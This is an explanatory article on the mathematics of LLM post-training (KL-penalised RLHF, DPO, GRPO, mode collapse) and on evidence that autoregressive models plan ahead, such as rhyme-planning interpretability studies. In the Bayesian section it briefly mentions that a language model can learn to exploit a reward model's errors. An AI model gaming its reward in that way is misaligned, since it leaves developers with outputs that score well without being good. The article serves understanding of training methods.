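Z is the sum of *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

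*r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + β ln Z

Substituting this into J(π) cancels *p*₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)).

The first part doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second part is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is smallest when the two are identical. J is therefore highest at π = π\*.

Suppose a base model responds to a question in three ways, and only the right answer earns a reward:

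| Response | Base model | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the question | 0.70 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.0002 |
| Right answer | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the right answer's probability by *e*², or 7.39, which gives 1.48. The other two responses stay at 0.70 and 0.10, because their multiplier is exp(0) = 1. Dividing each value by the total, Z = 2.28, gives the probabilities in the table. At β = 0.1, the right answer's multiplier is *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, so it gets nearly all the probability.

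At β = 0.5, the ideal policy fails to give the right answer 35% of the time because of the penalty. A model that always gave the right answer would earn a reward of 1, but a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5 = 0.805 would reduce its total, J, to 0.195. That is slightly lower than the base model's J of 0.20, which is its average reward. The ideal policy has J = 0.41.

Continuing the question also remains seven times as likely as a wrong answer, as in the base model, because both get zero reward. The optimum therefore depends on the starting model. If that model had given the right answer a probability of 0.001, the optimum at β = 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.007. A perfect SFT learner, by contrast, ends up with the distribution of the example answers wherever it starts.

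### Preferences without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the rearranged formula works in the other direction. It expresses the reward in terms of the best policy for that reward, so a language model can stand in for the reward model. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula removes β ln Z, which is the same for both answers to a prompt. The DPO loss for one comparison is then

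−ln σ(β ln(π(better)/*p*₀(better)) − β ln(π(worse)/*p*₀(worse))).

Training raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, with each measured against its initial probability. The answers already exist, so the generation loop doesn't run during training. Ideally, the answers are samples from the SFT model that serves as *p*₀, and humans have labeled which is better. If the answers come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model on the preferred answers and use the result as *p*₀.

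Before training, π equals *p*₀, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. With β = 0.5, doubling the better answer's probability and halving the worse one's reduces the loss to 0.41. Halving the better answer's probability and dividing the worse one's by eight gives the same loss. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the better answer less likely, provided the worse answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

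The ideal optimum is the same π\* as in RLHF, with rewards that fit the preferences. In the earlier example, contractors prefer answer A to answer B three times in four. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probabilities, the optimum at β = 1 makes A three times as likely as B, which matches the contractors' choices. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 3², or 9, and at β = 0.1 it is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so a mild majority preference can become a near-certainty in the trained model.

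The equivalence assumes that the data show how often people prefer each answer. Real data sets often contain only one judgement per pair. If every recorded judgement favours A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, so no finite gap minimises it. A separate reward model has the same problem if it is flexible enough and is trained on those judgements.

### Checked answers and GRPO

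In RLVR, a program supplies the reward, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* describes. Its own experiments took their rewards from a learned model that had trained on judgements of correctness, but the algorithm works the same way with a program:

1. Sample a group of answers to one question from the current model.
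2. Give each answer *i* a reward *rᵢ*.
3. Compute its advantage, *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean)/(standard deviation), from the rewards in the group.
4. Raise the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage, and lower it in answers with a negative one.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. If seven out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38, and the incorrect one has an advantage of −2.65. The same answer can therefore have a strong or weak effect on training, depending on how many of the model's other answers in the group are correct.

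The full objective for each token is

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β KL,

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so an update gains nothing by pushing a token further than that in the rewarded direction. It limits how fast the model changes, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it goes from *p*₀.

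Developers adjust this recipe. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and extended verifiable rewards from mathematics to other domains. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, multiplies a reward for accuracy by one for format, so an answer has to do well on both to earn a high reward.

With a KL penalty and rewards of 0 and 1, a perfect learner would again approach π\*, though dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward from question to question and makes the formula inexact. The methods compare as follows:

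| Objective | Who writes the training text | What a perfect learner reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, for other purposes | The distribution of the text |
| SFT | People or other models, as examples | The distribution of the example answers |
| RLHF | The model itself, during training | π\*, with a learned reward |
| DPO | Usually the SFT model, before training | π\*, with the reward that fits the comparisons |
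| RLVR with a KL penalty | The model itself, during training | Roughly π\*, with a reward from a program |
| RLVR without one | The model itself, during training | Any mixture of top-scoring answers |

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π\* has this form, with *p*₀ as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the best way to understand RLHF. In their view, fine-tuning updates the original model on the evidence that the text is good, and the KL penalty is a necessary part of that calculation rather than a convenient way to limit how far the model moves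 from the original.

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so the derivation in the paper's appendix assumes that rewards are never above zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the three-response example meets this condition and leaves π\* unchanged. At β = 0.5, the likelihood is then 1 for the right answer and *e*⁻², or about 0.135, for each of the other two responses.

A filter that kept every right answer and 13.5% of all other responses would keep 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.135 = 0.308 of the base model's responses. Right answers would make up 0.20/0.308, or 65%, of those, which is the probability in the table. Sampling from the base model and applying this filter would therefore produce the same distribution of outputs as perfect fine-tuning, without changing any weights. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and fine-tuning as two ways of approximating the same target.

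On this view, a fine-tuned model still predicts text, but it predicts how a text continues given that the text is good, where "good" means only what the reward measures. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is a proxy, and that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. When reward is the only objective, the optimal model puts all the probability on the highest-scoring texts, and the paper cites experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue where such training made the output less fluent and more repetitive. It also points to generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence from a target distribution in a way that isn't equivalent to RL and gets results comparable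 to KL-penalised RL.

Concentrating on the best answer is not obviously a fault, however. Someone who asks for 7 × 8 wants 56 every time, and a developer who wants variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues concede that caring only about the single best output can be reasonable in tasks such as translation. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor. Their argument is a good reason to want a distribution when someone will use the probabilities, but a weaker one when people judge the model only by whether it solved the problem.

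The paper also lists gaps in the theory. The Bayesian account doesn't explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. It also gives little help in choosing β. π\* is a mathematical target that a given network may be unable to express, so a real fine-tuned model only approximates the Bayesian answer.

### When the target is itself a single kind of answer

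GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach a less reassuring conclusion about variety. Z cancels when one compares two answers, *a* and *b*:

π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*) = (*p*₀(*a*)/*p*₀(*b*)) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

Suppose the starting model gives both answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes *e*¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other (more than 10⁴³). With a graded reward and a weak penalty, the target distribution itself is concentrated on the highest-scoring answers.

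*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. It bases this on a proof that any answer with a non-zero probability in the starting model keeps a non-zero probability in π\*. The proof is correct, but that probability can be so small, for example one in 10⁴³, that nobody will ever see the answer. The guarantee has practical value only when β is large compared with the differences in reward.

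When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, and the answers keep their original ratio whatever the value of β. If the base model's 0.20 probability of giving the right answer consists of 0.19 for a familiar proof and 0.01 for an unusual one, the familiar proof stays 19 times as likely even if a developer weakens the penalty.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format. They tried a range of values of β with an ordinary KL penalty, and in all but one of these runs the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. That number was usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to output.

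The theory explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, π\* keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it produces almost all 1s only if that ratio was already extreme. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because 1 is more likely than 2 under π\*. Some of the loss of variety must have come from the training process, in which the model learns from a limited number of its own samples and a chance imbalance early on can grow.

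GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the reward. If an answer is above a quality threshold but rarer than a common good answer, they add a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. In the example of the two proofs, the unusual one gets an extra β ln 19, which exactly cancels its disadvantage in *p*₀. In many runs with this change, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

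The Bayesian reading is compatible with both papers, since they use the same π\*, but it covers very different outcomes. When rewards are 0 or 1 and β is small, π\* is the starting model's distribution over correct answers, which fits the phrase "text given that it is good" well. A graded reward with the same β makes π\* closer to "text given that nothing scores higher".

The formula also depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. RLHF normally averages ln(π/*p*₀) over the trained model's answers. If the penalty instead averages ln(*p*₀/π) over the starting model's answers, the optimum is β*p*₀(*y*)/(Λ − *r*(*y*)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three responses, the right answer's probability at β = 0.1 would then be 0.92 instead of 0.9998.

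GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect have estimated the second kind of penalty when the first was intended. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds a related flaw. GRPO estimates the penalty from answers that an earlier version of the model generated, without correcting for the difference between versions, so its updates don't in general follow the intended objective. A model trained with GRPO therefore follows the Bayesian formula less closely than the stated objective implies.

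*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that periodically replaces *p*₀ with the current model. If the reward stayed fixed and each round reached its optimum, two rounds would multiply each answer's probability by exp(*r*/β) twice, which gives the same result as one round with β halved. Enough rounds would remove most of the restraint the penalty was meant to provide.

### Training without the penalty

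Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it for Olmo 3, as had become common practice. They say this allows less restricted updates, and report that it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation of the reward. *Aryabhata 2* dropped it because computing the penalty requires a second copy of the model in memory, and the project's two processors didn't have room for one.

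Without the penalty, the objective no longer depends on the starting model's proportions. A model that always writes the familiar proof scores the same as one that always writes the unusual proof, or one that writes correct answers in bizarre prose. The starting model still affects the result, because training begins with its weights and samples. But there is no π\* for the trained model to approximate, so the argument that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating doesn't apply to this stage. It still applies to the ideal version of Olmo 3's preceding stage, which used DPO.

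Korbak and colleagues expected RL without a KL penalty to degrade a model. Olmo 3 is evidence against this as a practical rule, at least when a program checks the answers and the starting model is already good. Their mathematical point about the optimum still stands, because a limited run with clipped updates can stop well before reaching that optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports their point. It argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that probabilities end up proportional to rewards.

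One apparent counterexample to Olmo 3 is *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made errors increase during training on tasks with a reward only at the end. But these models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured their distance from the recent version of the weights that had written the samples. The result shows the value of small updates to the weights, but it has little bearing on whether a language model needs to stay close to its pretrained distribution.

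### Matching a token and earning a reward

In pretraining, every position has a correct next token, the one in the text, whereas reinforcement learning only distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones. This difference is partly in the data, but how the objective scores the model matters even when the data are the same.

In the earlier example, where "pie" follows the context in seven cases out of ten and "tart" in three, cross-entropy is lowest when "pie" has a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the model instead draws one word, and a program pays it 1 if the word matches a randomly chosen case. If the model writes "pie" with probability *q*, its average reward is

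0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy is always to write "pie". Cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves and so rewards an honest account of the frequencies, whereas the reward depends only on the word the model drew.

The two kinds of training also supply different amounts of information. If a model gives the true next token a tiny probability, cross-entropy is very high and training raises that token's probability. RL can't show the model an answer it never samples. A model that is right 20% of the time will produce no correct answer in 17% of groups of eight, and one that is right 1% of the time will produce none in 92% of them. All the rewards in such a group are 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. When an answer is correct, GRPO gives every token in it the same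 advantage, including tokens in unnecessary steps or in mistakes that didn't affect the result.

SFT and GRPO change the weights in similar ways. *DeepSeekMath* writes each method's update as a sum over tokens, where each term is the gradient of the token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in GRPO it depends mainly on the advantage, so it can be large, small or negative.

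Rejection sampling fine-tuning falls between the two. The SFT model writes several answers to each question, a check keeps the correct ones, and the model then trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Every position has a target token, but it comes from an answer the model wrote and the check selected. A perfect learner would reach the starting model's distribution over correct answers, which is also the limit of π\* as β approaches zero when rewards are 0 and 1. Training with the next-token loss can therefore increase a reward if the reward is used to select the training text.

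*DeepSeekMath* compares these methods on a model with 1.3 billion weights. At first, rejection sampling did about equally well with answers from the SFT model or fresh answers from the current model. Fresh answers did clearly better later, once the two models had diverged. GRPO did better still. Unlike rejection sampling, it lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones. But GRPO also used graded scores from a reward model, while rejection sampling only checked whether answers were correct, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from penalising bad answers.

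## Why writing one token at a time does not prevent looking ahead

Whatever objective developers choose, the finished model still writes one token at a time. This doesn't show that it cannot plan, because the format doesn't determine what goes into the choice of each token. A person dictating a letter also produces one word at a time and can still plan ahead. Some critics conclude from the format alone that models cannot plan, but they need a further premise about errors, memory or what training rewards.

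### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known version of the argument. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides show that an answer of *n* tokens has a probability of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of being correct, "assuming independence of errors", where *e* is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers.

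Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate the argument with an error rate of 1% per token and an answer of 200 tokens. The chance of getting every token right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If better training halves the error rate, the chance still falls to 13% at about 400 tokens.

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) says in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. The result depends heavily on both assumptions. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine prompts out of ten and gets 10% of tokens wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1% per token, yet about 90% of its 200-token answers are entirely correct.

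Accounting for recovery from errors changes the result even more. The generation loop can't delete a token, but the model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Suppose a correct text has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a text that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of being corrected at each token. The chance that the text is in error then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, however long it gets. A 200-token answer has a 91% chance of being correct at the end, compared with 13% under LeCun's assumptions.

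The 10% is invented, and real recovery rates have to be measured. Long solutions provide some evidence. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reports, the physicist Adam Brown pointed out that current models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. At an error rate of 1% with no recovery, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would contain no errors less than once in 10²¹ attempts. A model that regularly solves problems with reasoning of that length must have a far lower error rate or recover from most of its errors.

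Fine-tuning can directly affect how well a model recovers from its mistakes. Teacher forcing trains the model to recover only from mistakes similar to those that people made and corrected in writing. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, including its mistakes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards therefore fixes the problem of compounding errors, although it makes the model's probabilities a less reliable guide to how often things happen.

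Compounding errors, where they occur, can stop a model from carrying out a plan, but they don't show that it lacked one. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if the model predicts each step well, software that checks its steps and backtracks after a mistake could still recover the plan.

LeCun still considers language models essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), and his company has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from images, video and other sensory data. He could be right even if the formula is wrong, because his position also rests on what text leaves out about the physical world.

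### What later steps can use

Another version of the argument is that the network starts afresh at each token. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, accepts this premise although it defends language models. It says that any strategies exist only within the computation for one token and "are cleared at each step".

A transformer that writes one token at a time can still keep information about how a sentence should end available while it produces the words in between. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at position 10 depend only on the first ten tokens, so they stay the same as the text grows, and attention at every later position can draw on them. Software usually stores the results it needs from earlier positions, but recomputing them would give the same values.

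Generating one token at a time does force a model to make a choice at each step. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues object in *Thinking into the Future* that this prevents the model from exploring several continuations, and that every token gets the same amount of computation. They propose a training method called latent lookahead to address this. These limitations are real, but the model can still base each choice on what is likely to follow.

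### How a reward at the end reaches the first token

In RLHF and RLVR, the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. The KL-penalised optimum, π\*, shows how that reward should affect each token in the answer.

For whole answers, π\*(*y*) is *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β), divided by *Z*. Let *s* be the text so far, and let *W*(*s*) be the average of exp(*r*/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer from there. Adding up π\* over every answer that begins with *s* gives *p*₀(*s*)*W*(*s*)/*Z*. Doing the same for *s* followed by a token *a*, and dividing the second result by the first, gives

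π\*(*a* | *s*) = *p*₀(*a* | *s*) × *W*(*sa*)/*W*(*s*).

A token's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the expected value of exp(*r*/β) after that token, then divided by *W*(*s*) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the first token of an answer is either *x* or *y*. The starting model prefers *x*, which leads to a good ending 10% of the time, while *y* leads to one 80% of the time. A good ending has a reward of 1, a bad ending has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. A good ending therefore has a weight of *e*², or 7.39, and a bad ending has a weight of 1. For *x*, *W* is 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64.

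| First token | Old probability | *W* | Product | New probability | Good endings, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.90 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 0.71 | 10% → 45% |
| *y* | 0.10 | 6.11 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 80% → 97% |

The probability of *y* nearly triples, although *y* by itself earns no reward. The tokens after *x* and *y* also become more likely to lead to a good ending, and the overall share of good endings rises from 17% to 60%. Weakening the penalty further moves the probability of *y* towards 0.47 but no higher, because *x* begins 9 of every 17 good endings in the starting model. Once the later tokens almost always reach a good ending from either start, avoiding *x* adds little reward.

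Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set this out in *From r to Q\** as a series of decisions. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the reward comes with the token that ends the answer. Each partial answer has a value, *V*, the highest reward that any policy can expect from that point after paying the KL penalty. In the notation above, *V*(*s*) = β ln *W*(*s*). The value at one step follows from the values one token later:

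*V*(*s*) = β ln Σ *p*₀(*a* | *s*) exp(*V*(*sa*)/β).

At the end of an answer, *V* is the reward, so one can calculate all the values by working backwards. This relation is a form of the Bellman equation, the standard tool for problems in which early choices affect later rewards. In the example, *V* is 0.37 before the first token, 0.25 after *x* and 0.91 after *y*.

The same equations give each token a score, β ln(π\*(*a* | *s*)/*p*₀(*a* | *s*)) = *V*(*sa*) − *V*(*s*), which is how much the token changes the answer's prospects. The score is −0.12 for *x* and +0.54 for *y*. DPO's loss contains the sum of these scores over an answer. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens even though its data contain only comparisons of whole answers.

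In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derive the relation from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model scores complete answers and converts the scores into probabilities, so how an answer ends affects the probability of its first token. They prove that every such model corresponds to exactly one distribution over next tokens, in which each token's score includes the value of everything that could follow it. The ideal result of RL with a KL penalty is an energy-based model, and training pushes a network that writes from left to right toward that result.

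Calculating those scores exactly would require going through every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10⁵³ answers of ten tokens. RL uses samples instead. Of 1,000 answers sampled from the starting model in the example, about 900 begin with *x*, and 90 of those end well. About 100 begin with *y*, and 80 of those end well. On balance, GRPO therefore raises the probability of *y* and lowers that of *x*. If *y* had started with a probability of 0.0001, the sample would probably have contained no answers beginning with *y*.

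The theorems therefore describe the ideal optimum and don't guarantee that training will find it. Blondel and colleagues treat the model as a table with a separate entry for every text, and their main equivalence result leaves out the errors of real training. They also show that an imperfect model's KL divergence from the ideal is at most twice the maximum answer length times the largest error in any next-token score. With answers of up to 200 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 4, which is too loose to be much of a guarantee. Their experiments confirmed the theory on tiny models with small vocabularies, for which they could compute everything exactly.

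The equations also do not show that a particular model looks ahead. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for *some* reward assigned to its tokens, so this is true even of a network with random weights.

Blondel and colleagues also apply their result to ordinary next-token training. They attribute failures such as the one on the path-star task to the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the loss, not to the loss itself, because the best possible next-token predictor takes later tokens into account. This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's findings, since they also accept that a suitable predictor exists.

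### How later losses shape earlier computation

Next-token training can teach a network to prepare for later tokens, even though each term of the loss concerns a single token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all positions. The vectors at position 5 feed, through attention, into the predictions at later positions, so an error at position 40 can change how the network learns to process position 5. The mask keeps later tokens out of the input at position 5, but their losses still affect the computation there.

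Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which earlier vectors could help later predictions. In "pre-caching", training leads the network to compute features that are useless for the current token but help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at each position could not adjust the computation at earlier positions. This training does not reward pre-caching, but breadcrumbs can still occur.

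The first experiment used a task that calls for preparation. At each position the model receives a random number and a switch. It has to return the number if the switch is off, or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer, so the model does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it.

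The ordinary models did this. Their losses were below 0.1 at every switch frequency, while those of the myopic models ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, which is the loss of a model that always answers zero. The ordinary models learned to prepare even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, which means about 90% of the stored sines were never needed.

The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the small GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a third model that couldn't use information from earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of context without deliberate preparation for later tokens.

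In a further test, they trained a model to predict only the current token, using the ordinary model's vectors for the earlier text. It reached 3.26, 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

The effect grew with model size in a repeat of the comparison on the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. These runs started from pretrained models and again used passages of 64 tokens. Because the trend comes from small models and short texts, it doesn't show how much preparation a far larger model does over several pages.

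### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyme is a convenient test of looking ahead because the writer knows before starting a line what sound it must end on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They trained a more interpretable stand-in for part of the network. It consists of 30 million "features", which are signals that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses about which features led to a given word, then tested these hypotheses by changing the features in the original model.

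Claude continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, "habit" became a likely ending. When they added a feature for "green", the line tended to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change at any other token had no effect.

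The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features made "like a" more likely, and suppressing them led Claude to use a different construction that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the model can form and use such a plan, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model improvised in the other poems or the method missed the features. They got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published examples as successes. Since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a fine-tuned model, the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the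 ability to plan.

### Planning in base and fine-tuned models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, comparing base and instruction-tuned versions. They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhymes. To turn one rhyme into another, they took the difference between the average internal vectors for the two sets of lines and added it at a single token near the end of the opening line.

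Given the opening line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model ended its second line with "every trick". After the intervention towards words like "pain", its most common ending was "sun and rain". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme had without the intervention.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance. A second task used questions whose answers took "a" or "an", such as "a heart" or "an eye". Shifting the vector at the end of the question towards the other noun also changed the article, which the model writes before the noun. Both effects appeared in base models, so next-token training is enough to produce some preparation.

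The instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher on these measures, and Maar and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen planning. But the tuned models also rhymed more reliably, and all the rhyme measures rose and fell together. So fine-tuning might have improved the ability to plan a rhyme, or it might have made the models more likely to treat the second line as one that should rhyme.

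In the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, components that each compute a weighted average of earlier positions. Both heads draw on the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Changing only the output of these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets. In this model, attention therefore carries information from the end of one line to the words of the next.

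The effect at "brick" is harder to interpret because changing the vector there could create a new plan or merely change the sound that the model later tries to match. The line break is a better test because it has no sound of its own, but changes there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found a similar pattern. They could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break in all three model families they tested, but only Gemma 3 27B used that information when it wrote the line.

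*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model is planning only if one internal representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet it in simple cases, such as when a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

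How much a model looks ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's internal vectors contain about future tokens. On one task, this information decreased steadily with distance, but on a long path-finding task it remained high for later tokens, even with ordinary next-token training.

All these experiments test for plans inside the network. A model that writes out its reasoning can also put a plan into the text, where every later step can use it, but the experiments don't cover this.

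## How fine-tuning changes a model's predictions and the variety of its answers

A base model and its fine-tuned versions share an architecture, so researchers can give them the same input and attribute any difference in their probabilities to the later training. Most of this evidence comes from open models, because companies such as OpenAI rarely release the base versions of their products. However, fine-tuning usually changes the data and the loss function together, so researchers can't tell from the comparison alone which of them caused a difference.

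### Predicting ordinary text

Base models are very good at predicting the next token, the task they were trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of web text, revealing the right answer after each guess. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Practice didn't help much. Seven participants who each made more than 500 guesses, over about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap comes from awkward word fragments, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

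RLHF rewards answers that people like, but it doesn't directly reward a model for staying good at predicting text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models with that of versions trained with RLHF. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

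The RLHF versions had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text. These included web pages and encyclopaedia articles, but also conversations between people and chat assistants, the kind of text the RLHF versions were trained to produce. RLHF moves probability towards the answers that earn the highest reward, and most answers in real conversations are not among them.

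Li and colleagues then trained every model further on text from each collection, using the ordinary next-token loss. The RLHF versions still did worse than the base models. A perfect learner would have caught up, so the remaining gap must come from the limits of real training. They claim only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover. Longer training might have recovered more of it.

Perplexity can rise because a model ranks the candidate tokens correctly but is overconfident, or because it ranks them wrongly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues ignored the probabilities and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one at the end of a narrative passage. After RLHF, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for Llama 2 7B and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B version, so the ranking had become worse too. The share of final words predicted exactly fell from 68% to 57%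 in the smaller model, but only from 68% to 66% in the larger one.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed both pretraining and post-training, so the decline may be larger or smaller in current models. To limit the decline, developers can continue some next-token training during fine-tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

### Confidence and repetition in the model's own text

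RLHF appears to make a model more confident mainly when it is continuing its own text. In that setting, the RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7 on both their own text and human-written text. On human-written text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, counting only tokens given a probability above 10⁻⁸.

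To find out what these confident passages contain, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the share for the base model.

Both models used nucleus sampling, which considers only the likeliest tokens, up to a chosen total probability. The researchers set this total at 0.9 for the RLHF model and 0.7 for the base model, which gave the two about the same proportion of distinct short phrases. The RLHF model's repetition is therefore concentrated in long stretches that recur in the same order, with more varied text between them. Aligning the answers with software built for DNA and protein sequences showed that they overlapped most near their beginnings and ends.

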